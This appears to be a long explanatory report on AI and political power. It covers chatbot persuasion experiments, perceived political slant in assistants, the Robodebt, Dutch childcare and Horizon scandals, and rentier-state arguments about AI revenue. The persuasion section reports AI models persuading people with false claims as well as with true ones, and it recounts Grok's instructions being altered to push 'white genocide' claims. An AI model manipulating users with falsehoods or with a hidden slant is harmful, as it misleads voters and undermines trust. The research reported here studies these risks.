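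The AI systems shifted people's opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Those debaters reached 9.7 points, but the AI still clearly beat them.

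The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

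Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. Participants were also paid to have a long conversation, which a campaign can't arrange for most voters. But people who use an assistant every day might have many such conversations, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up.

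### Do current assistants lean to one side?

The models in these experiments were told to persuade, but most people who use a chatbot just ask it questions. In a 2024 experiment closer to ordinary use, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three chatbots, none of which had been told to favour anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

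In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On most of the questions, people saw the answers as leaning left, and Republicans and Democrats largely agreed. The perceived slant shrank when the researchers asked the models to be neutral. The study measured readers' perceptions, which may themselves be biased.

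Anthropic published a different test that November. It gave models matching requests from opposite political sides and checked whether they helped equally well. Anthropic rated its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed 94 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 66 per cent. It used one of its own models to grade the answers, including Claude's. Suppliers have since replaced these models, so all three results are only weak evidence about the assistants people use today.

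None of this indicates that a supplier set out to help a party. A political lean can come from the texts a model learned from or from the people who rated its answers during training. But deliberately changing a model's answers takes very little work. For several hours in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company said somebody had altered Grok's standing instructions without permission. Users noticed because the answers were absurd. A slight change in how an assistant describes a tax proposal would attract much less attention.

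### The dispute over elections

Several researchers think fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that making misinformation cheaper to produce would change little, because false stories were already plentiful and most people give them little attention. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections during 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

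Earlier work on campaigns also gives reason for doubt. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Voters know which party they prefer and hear from many sources. Hause Lin and colleagues reported larger effects in an AI experiment published in 2025, but these also depended on how settled voters' opinions were. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, while similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10.

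This evidence is persuasive about fake videos and campaign messages, but less so about assistants. Rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, whereas a supplier that slanted its assistant would push all its users in the same direction. Suppose 30 per cent of voters consult one company's assistant about an election and one in fifty of them switches from one candidate to the other. That would move 0.6 per cent of voters and change the gap between the candidates by 1.2 points, which is enough to decide some elections, though not most. The German estimates similarly suggest that control of the radio gave whoever had it a few extra points, which mattered because the parties were already competing for power on other grounds.

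Other researchers expect AI to help citizens check politicians. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found in randomised trials in Britain that talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. In their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI can also strengthen watchdogs. The Californian news organisation CalMatters, for example, uses AI to search legislators' speeches, votes and donations for possible stories.

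In 2016, volunteers in Brazil built Rosie, a program that looked for suspicious expense claims by members of the lower house and posted them on Twitter. An investigator would have needed months to read so many receipts. Rosie could check the claims only because the lower house publishes them. A government that wanted to avoid this kind of scrutiny could stop publishing them without influencing any AI company.

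## What happened when governments automated decisions and nobody answered for them?

Government offices relied on computers to judge people long before chatbots existed. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands used them to demand money from benefit claimants and parents who did not owe it. The British Post Office used figures from its accounting software to prosecute branch managers for stealing money that had never gone missing. All three countries had independent courts, a free press and elected parliaments throughout. Each later held an official inquiry that questioned witnesses under oath, so there is good evidence of who knew what and when.

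### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefit had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office held only the total that an employer had paid someone over a year or part of one. The Department of Human Services wanted to compare these totals with the fortnightly reports and recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, the department relied heavily on *income averaging*. It divided a person's yearly wages equally among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, put the plan forward for the 2015 budget, and a pilot began that year.

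Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she has earned nothing. Her wages for the year come to A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She is entitled to the full A$550 while out of work, but on the averaged income she would lose 60 per cent of A$900, or A$540, and be entitled to only A$10. The department would therefore claim back A$540 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$7,020, from someone who owed nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned a steady A$1,000 all year. The errors fell on people whose work was casual, seasonal or interrupted, as it often is for those who need benefits.

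Before 2015, staff sometimes averaged incomes, but they also contacted employers and asked for payslips, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme left claimants to gather that evidence themselves. By late 2016 the department was sending up to 20,000 letters a week, asking people to explain differences in their earnings from years earlier. Anyone who had thrown away old payslips, or never received the letter, could end up with a debt and be pursued by a debt collector. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 the welfare agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne.

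The robodebt scheme ran until November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

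Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew of their advice, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt, and officials never asked for a final version.

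Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals had reached the same view. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports "numerous" decisions against averaging while the scheme was running. The department could cancel the debt in each case and keep using averaging, because the tribunal's rulings did not bind it in other cases. It never appealed to a court whose ruling would have set a binding precedent.

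Legal aid lawyers challenged the debts in court in 2019. When Madeleine Masterton sued, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. It also refunded Deanna Amato, but it still owed her interest, so her case continued. In November the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, based on their expected income and hours, and the parents pay the rest. For years the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any of that year's benefit. A family that received €12,000 and owed €2,000 itself, but had receipts for only €1,800, would have had to repay the whole €12,000 because of the missing €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading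 of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead.

Enforcement became harsher after television reports in 2013 about gangs who had brought Bulgarians into the Netherlands to claim benefits. An anti-fraud team began to investigate childminding agencies. If the team suspected an agency, it could stop the benefits of every parent who used that agency, because its rule of thumb was that about 80 per cent of them would be at fault. In 2014 about 300 families lost their benefits because they had used the same agency in Eindhoven. Many of these parents had foreign roots. Officials often would not tell them which document was missing.

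From 2013 the benefits office also ran a risk model, a statistical program trained on past applications that staff had marked correct or incorrect. It scored each new application, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The Dutch privacy regulator ruled the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

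The model did less of the damage than accounts of a "racist algorithm" imply. The anti-fraud team found the Eindhoven families through the agency they used, not through risk scores. The all-or-nothing rule could ruin a family no matter how officials came to look at its file. Without that rule, a biased model would still have unfairly put foreigners through more checks than other people, but a family that made a small mistake would have owed only a small amount.

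In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, advised senior managers that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pressing their case, two members of parliament from different parties pursued it, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*.

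### Horizon

Self-employed postmasters run most British Post Office branches under contract. Fujitsu's accounting software, Horizon, recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office usually made the postmaster pay the difference. But bugs sometimes made Horizon's figure wrong. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) recounts that one postmaster, a Mr Latif, moved £2,000 between two terminals and saw it disappear from the system. The Post Office had trusted him to train other postmasters, yet it disputed his account in court.

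Before the first branches received Horizon in 1999, some Fujitsu employees knew that it could produce false losses, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Its chair, Wyn Williams, concluded that a number of Post Office staff also knew or should have known, yet the organisation kept up "the fiction that its data was always accurate". In 2010 staff from the two companies discussed a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. The Court of Appeal quotes a note from that discussion, whose author worried that news of the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon" in future disputes. Fujitsu could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, and the change could look as if the postmaster had made it.

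The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, so the supposed victim of the thefts also investigated them and decided whom to charge. Many postmasters had signed accounts they knew did not balance, because otherwise they could not go on trading. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to admit false accounting, since a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. Some innocent people therefore pleaded guilty.

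Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. At least 50 more were prosecuted but not convicted, and thousands paid for losses that never occurred. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not confirm the connection but considers it a real possibility.

Simon Clarke, a barrister whose firm handled prosecutions for the Post Office, advised in July 2013 that the Post Office's main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped almost all its Horizon prosecutions that autumn, but it did not give Clarke's advice to the people already convicted in those prosecutions. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Disclosure note in relation to the context for ‘The Clarke Advice’* shows that lawyers did not schedule the advice for release to them until late 2020.

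By then the postmasters had mostly won their argument. *Computer Weekly* had published some of their stories in 2009, and Alan Bates and others had formed a campaign group the same year. About 555 postmasters sued, and in 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found evidence that 22 bugs had lasting effects on branch accounts. According to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), the appeal court quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in 2021. Hundreds of others stood until 2024. A television drama about the postmasters caused public anger that January, and Parliament passed a law that quashed the remaining convictions in bulk.

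### Compensation and punishment by late 2026

Britain had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people by 30 September 2026 and settled 87 per cent of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Nearly all of this was public money. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reported that in June a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment.

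In 2020 Australia cancelled all debts based on averaging. It also agreed to a class-action settlement that the press valued at A$1.2 billion, but most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Netherlands offers each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had accepted more than 40,000 as victims. Assessing their further losses was likely to take until at least 2027.

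Individuals have faced far less. The NACC at first declined to investigate the six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but began an investigation in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reports that Withnell and Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors, because their most important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as a rejection of the royal commission's finding that he had misled Cabinet. The head of the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS 2026) called the outcome devastating for the victims.

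Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports that British police are focusing on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12. Police have not yet sent any files to prosecutors for a decision on charges, and earlier in 2026 they expected this to take until late 2027 or early 2028. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its volumes on who was to blame, because the people it criticises have a right to respond first. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost her CBE, a royal honour, in 2024.

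Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The cabinet resigned that month, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March and led the next government. Sandra Palmen joined a later cabinet in December 2024 as the junior minister responsible for compensation.

These results illustrate Bovens's account of the problem of many hands. Australia judged officials by their own contributions and could prove that one person misled colleagues in 2015 and another misled an ombudsman in 2017, but nobody answered for the scheme as a whole. The Dutch called the people at the top to account, which led to an immediate resignation but few lasting consequences for the man who resigned. Compensation holds the whole organisation liable, but the money comes from taxpayers, including the people who suffered.

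### What the computers contributed

None of these systems resembled today's AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that any claimant could do on paper. Horizon was bookkeeping software with bugs. Of the three, only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and it selected files for people to examine. So the harm did not depend on machines that nobody could understand. Many Australians worked out what was wrong with their debts and told the government, but it kept sending letters. Explaining a decision does little to help claimants if the office responsible can ignore their reply.

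People made the most important decisions, mostly before any computer ran. Ministers wanted savings or a crackdown on fraud, and officials chose to treat weak evidence as grounds for taking money. In Australia and Britain, people who knew about the defects then had their careers or their employer's reputation to protect. A more accurate program would have helped with Horizon, where bugs created the false losses, but it would have done little for the Dutch parents, because the rule that ruined them was working as officials intended.

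Automation removed a practical limit on the harm. Morrison is right that averaging was an old practice, and his statement cites the NACC's report on this. But a department whose staff review cases by hand cannot investigate 20,000 a week. At three hours per case, that would take 1,600 full-time employees. Those employees would also have seen the payslips and talked to the people concerned, and some of the staff might have objected.

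### What the cases have in common

Accounts of these scandals often agree that officials reversed the burden of proof, presumed the computer was right, ignored their lawyers and left victims with nowhere to appeal. Two American systems provide a check on whether this pattern holds more widely.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to find fraud and impose penalties, often without anyone reviewing the case. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread people's earnings evenly over weeks when they had not worked. Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire, which many never saw because the agency posted it to online accounts they no longer used. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment. The state settled a class action for $20 million in 2022.

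Arkansas introduced an algorithm in 2016 to decide how many hours of help disabled people would receive at home, a decision nurses had previously made. Some people lost nearly half their hours, including Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and went from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal aid lawyers later discovered that the software did not properly account for cerebral palsy. A state judge struck the system down in 2018 because officials had not given the public adequate notice of the change.

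| Case | Did people have to disprove the finding? | Did officials presume the output was accurate? | Did they disregard legal advice? | Where could people appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | If the person did not reply | Yes, before it began | A tribunal that ruled on one debt at a time |
| Dutch benefits | Partly | No, they presumed fraud | Yes, in 2017 | Courts that upheld the harsh rule until 2019 |
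| Horizon | Yes | Yes | Partly, in 2013 | Criminal courts that lacked crucial evidence |
| MiDAS | Yes | Yes | No known case | Hearings that many people learned of too late |
| Arkansas | No accusation to disprove | Yes | No known case | Hearings without a usable explanation |

The reversed burden of proof fits Robodebt and Horizon best. A government that claims a debt should normally have to prove it, and a prosecutor always has to prove theft. New Law Journal quotes the Court of Appeal's finding that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by insisting that Horizon was reliable. English law made this easier. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament then abolished that requirement. Courts presumed that a computer worked unless somebody produced evidence that it did not, and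 in Horizon cases Fujitsu held that evidence.

The Dutch parents' case is a weaker example, because anyone who applies for a benefit has to show that they qualify, so asking for receipts was ordinary. But the office stopped payments first, demanded repayment for the whole year, and often withheld information parents needed to answer.

All three cases share a presumption against the individual. That presumption can come from a machine's reputation, a budget target or prejudice, so trust in computers does not explain all three cases either. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was right. Australian officials knew that an average could be wrong, and in theory their letters gave people a chance to correct it, but the officials treated silence as agreement. In the Netherlands, the anti-fraud team distrusted a group of parents, and that distrust did not depend on a computer being right.

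Legal advice came at different stages. The Australian lawyers gave theirs before the scheme started, so following it could have prevented the whole episode. Palmen wrote after the Eindhoven families had lost their benefits, and Clarke after nearly all the convictions. Acting fully on their advice would have brought redress years earlier, but it would not have undone the original harm. The Post Office followed part of Clarke's advice and ended the prosecutions, which makes its failure to inform the people already convicted more troubling.

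Victims did have a forum in Bovens's sense, since every system in the table allowed some kind of appeal. Australia's tribunal understood the problem but could only cancel individual debts. English judges could acquit, and sometimes did, but the Post Office had not disclosed the known faults to them. Dutch judges had the power and much of the information they needed, but for years they agreed with the tax authority. Making the software open to inspection could not have fixed that failure, which lasted until the judges changed their minds.

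All this evidence is biased. These systems are famous because they failed badly and lawyers, journalists or inquiries exposed them. Governments also automate a great deal of routine work that nobody investigates, and some of that work is accurate. The five cases help explain how an automated scheme can go on harming people, but they cannot show how often that happens.

### Would people have made fewer mistakes?

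Human officials make many mistakes too. Britain's disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, depends on human assessors and caseworkers, and in recent years claimants have won about two-thirds of the appeals that tribunals heard. This does not mean that two-thirds of all decisions are wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Human decisions can also be inconsistent. A 2007 study of American asylum cases by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88 per cent.

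Caseworkers can also discriminate. In 2009, Sanford Schram and colleagues asked welfare case managers in Florida what they would do about invented clients who had broken a rule. When the file mentioned an earlier sanction, the managers were more likely to punish a client with a Black-sounding name than an otherwise identical one with a white-sounding name. The Dutch scandal also involved considerable human prejudice, and the anti-fraud team would still have been there without the risk model.

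Michigan comes closest to a direct comparison between fraud findings made by software alone and those involving a person. The state reviewed about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone and found that 85 per cent were wrong. Of about 22,600 others in which a person had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. Human involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have received clearer ones. Their error rate was still too high to be reassuring. But the system had already marked these claimants as suspects, so we can infer little from that rate about how accurate staff would have been without it.

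Studies of prediction generally favour statistical rules over expert judgement. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that mechanical rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than experts. The experts did clearly better in only a small minority of comparisons. But most of these studies compared forecasts that somebody could later check. Robodebt had a different problem, because it used a guess about income when a payslip would have shown the real figure.

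People using an algorithm can make better decisions than people alone. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in Colorado in which some child-protection workers saw an algorithm's risk score while deciding which reports to investigate. The children in those cases had over a fifth fewer hospital visits for injuries than children whose workers saw no score. The workers often departed from the score, and the researchers think it may have freed them to concentrate on other information in the report. Unlike the staff who might have stopped Robodebt, these workers made the decision themselves and had the family's details in front of them.

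Automation can also make mistakes easier to correct once a government admits them. Because Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, Australia could identify the debts based on averaged income and cancel them together. Dutch officials had judged each family's case individually, so others have spent years going through files to work out who was a victim and what each person lost.

Fujitsu also kept detailed audit data on branch transactions that could have exposed Horizon's mistakes. Fraser called this data the best evidence of what had happened in a disputed account. Getting it from Fujitsu took time and money, so the Post Office generally used less reliable management reports.

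## Do governments that need their people less also answer to them less?

The Australian and British governments eventually compensated people they had wrongly accused, after years of pressure from lawyers, journalists and campaigners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments give way to pressure partly because they need the people who apply it. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, elections and courts might survive while governments lost much of their reason to respect them.

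### The dependence argument

Kulveit and colleagues think a state's need for its citizens' taxes, work and obedience may do more than elections to keep it acting in their interests. They add that this implicit check is easy to overlook because no state has ever existed without it.

This check can disappear without anyone planning it. A ministry that replaces clerks with AI saves money, and a country that refuses to automate risks falling behind its rivals. As AI produces more of the national income, the government collects more tax from AI companies and less from wages. It then has less to gain from educating people and less to lose by restricting their rights. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but votes have little effect on what the government does. In the worst outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs even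 though the economy is rich.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the money, would give the government a power over its citizens that it lacks today, because people would depend on the state for income and the state would no longer need their taxes.

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI with oil. A *rentier state* lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its citizens, so it earns little by making them more productive. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs workers and knows that its wells will run dry. They also suggest watching how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about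 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A government that relied on AI companies as much as these two rely on oil would have begun to resemble a rentier state.

Needing people does not make a ruler answer to them unless they can withhold what the ruler needs. Plague killed at least a third of Europe's population after 1347 and made labour scarce. English peasants gradually escaped serfdom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries because they could stop peasants from leaving. Kulveit and colleagues count public education among the benefits of dependence, but the political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that governments often expanded primary schooling after rebellions to teach obedience.

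### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory gives a more exact account of why some rulers serve the public. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone who could have a say in choosing the ruler, and the *winning coalition* is the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep. In a democracy, the coalition is roughly as many voters as it takes to win an election, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

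Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100. If he needs 10 supporters, he can pay them 10 each, but if he needs 1,000, he can pay them only 0.1 each. Suppose also that clean water for the whole country costs 50 and is worth 1 to each person. If the ruler with 10 supporters provided it, each supporter would get 5 in cash and 1 in water, which is less than the 10 they would get in cash alone, so he doesn't provide it. If the ruler with 1,000 supporters provided it, each would get 0.05 in cash and 1 in water, more than ten times what cash alone could provide. Clean water is the better way to reward supporters once there are more than 50 of them, and it also benefits everyone else in the country.

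For a coalition of a given size, a larger selectorate makes supporters more loyal. If any of 10,000 people could fill the ruler's ten places, a supporter who helps a rival to power has about one chance in a thousand of a place in the new coalition. He will tolerate a lot before taking that risk, so the ruler can pay him less and keep the difference.

The theory's statistical support is weaker than its logic. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the original tests had not properly separated coalition size from other features of democracy, and that most of the results disappeared once this was corrected. Free elections come with newspapers, courts and opposition parties, so it is hard to tell which of these leads governments to provide clean water.

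The example also shows a gap in the argument about AI, because the source of the 100 does not matter. A prime minister who needs millions of votes still has to offer public services, whether the budget comes from wages or from data centres. Depending less on taxpayers would change this only if it also let her stay in office with fewer supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggested in 2010 how that might happen. Rulers facing unrest want to restrict things that help people organise, such as a free press and the right to assemble. Doing so damages the economy, which hurts a ruler who relies on taxes much more than one who relies on oil or foreign aid.

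### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, carried out the first careful statistical test of the rentier-state idea. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, rating each one's democracy from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion and other differences, he found that countries more dependent on oil exports became less democratic over the next five years. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on that scale.

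Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the dependence argument, because farming employs many people and they usually receive the income first, whereas mines and oil fields need few workers and pay the state directly. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments can tax less and spend more on favours, they can afford larger security forces, and oil wealth does not bring the education and varied jobs that tend to accompany democracy.

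The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people with no oil exports that found a field producing $10 billion worth of oil a year. He calculated that it would lose 0.93 points if its income per person were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. He saw no harm to democracy from oil in Norway, Britain or the United States. In his book *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50 per cent more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers.

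But Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and Ross's comparison may have missed some of them. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dealt with this by comparing each country with itself as its oil income changed, using records going back to 1800. They found no tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Ross had already reported in a footnote to his 2001 article that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he made the comparison within countries.

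Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. As late as 1949, only four countries produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, so most of the long record shows almost no oil production. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and the money began to reach rulers.

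The political effect appeared soon afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of the producers. Most of 53 resource-rich countries had become more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross rejected this as a counterargument. Countries without oil had improved more, so the oil states had fallen behind.

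This timing is good evidence for the dependence argument, because oil seems to have begun protecting autocrats once they received the money from it. But the break also coincides with the wave of democratisation that swept Latin America and eastern Europe and largely missed the Middle East. Smith and Waldner (2021) trace the supposed worldwide oil curse to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. Their earlier article, *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020), argues that oil may also have affected which places on the Arabian Peninsula became countries. If oil helped Qatar's monarchy stay independent while similar monarchies without oil were absorbed by larger neighbours, studying only the surviving countries exaggerates how far oil protects autocrats.

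Latin America doesn't fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and its oil-rich dictatorships more likely to democratise. Dunning argues that the rich in very unequal societies fear that voters will tax them heavily, and that oil money eases this fear by paying for public services without drawing on their wealth. Money from AI might reassure the rich in the same way, unless they own the AI companies that voters want to tax.

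In a later review of the evidence, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The argument about AI depends on a broader claim, because Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, also worry about countries that are already democracies. The oil record supports the prediction that AI revenue would help existing autocrats much more than it supports the worry about democracies.

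### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Autocrats with plenty of oil differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

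Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Sultan Qaboos came to power in Oman during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, so he had reason to win people over with schools and clinics. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would help people under AI, partly because rulers might detect and suppress revolts more easily. They also point out that a ruler can withdraw concessions once the threat has passed.

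Norway avoided the curse. It had been a stable democracy for decades when companies found large oil fields in 1969, with honest officials, working courts and newspapers that scrutinised the government. The state puts its oil income into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per person. A rule that governments have mostly followed limits spending to about 3 per cent of the fund a year, roughly its expected return after inflation.

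Norway is a weaker test of the dependence argument than it looks. *The Intelligence Curse* lists it among countries that earn most of their income from resources, but puts oil at only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and the government still needs them to work. Norway's experience shows that an established democracy can handle a huge windfall, but not what would happen if the government no longer needed its taxpayers.

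### Does paying tax make people demand more?

Countries differ in too many ways for historical comparisons to settle whether taxation itself makes citizens more demanding. Experiments can isolate the effect of taxation. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began a property tax campaign, and the economist Jonathan Weigel arranged for the government to choose the campaign's neighbourhoods at random. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before. Across 356 neighbourhoods, the campaign raised the share of property owners who paid the tax from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent.

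Weigel then measured how many residents attended public meetings with the government or submitted written evaluations of its work. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, even though most residents in the taxed neighbourhoods still paid no tax. The time and travel involved were worth roughly a day's household income, so taking part required more commitment than answering a survey. Weigel suggests that the collectors' visits convinced people that the state was more capable than they had thought, and therefore worth complaining to.

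Laura Paler tested a different part of the argument with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Java, Indonesia. She led some of them to think of the district's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the district's leader. But when Paler also told people how the government had spent the money, the windfall group reacted much as the tax group did.

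By contrast, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues reported in 2019 that people in Ghana and Uganda demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes. The two sets of findings are compatible if taxation matters mainly because it makes people notice the government and what it spends. A government living on AI revenue could then face less public pressure, though good public information about its budget might make up part of the difference. None of the experiments ran long enough to show whether citizens who demand more accountability actually get it.

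### Soldiers and the vote

Military service is the other contribution that historians often connect with political rights. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews work on why rulers agreed to share power and notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Governments needed millions of men to fight and could recruit them more easily by offering something in return. A vote was a more credible promise than a pension, because soldiers could later use it to make the government pay them.

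Britain in 1918 fits well with the idea that governments answer more to people they need. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to over 21 million. It lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war, and barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

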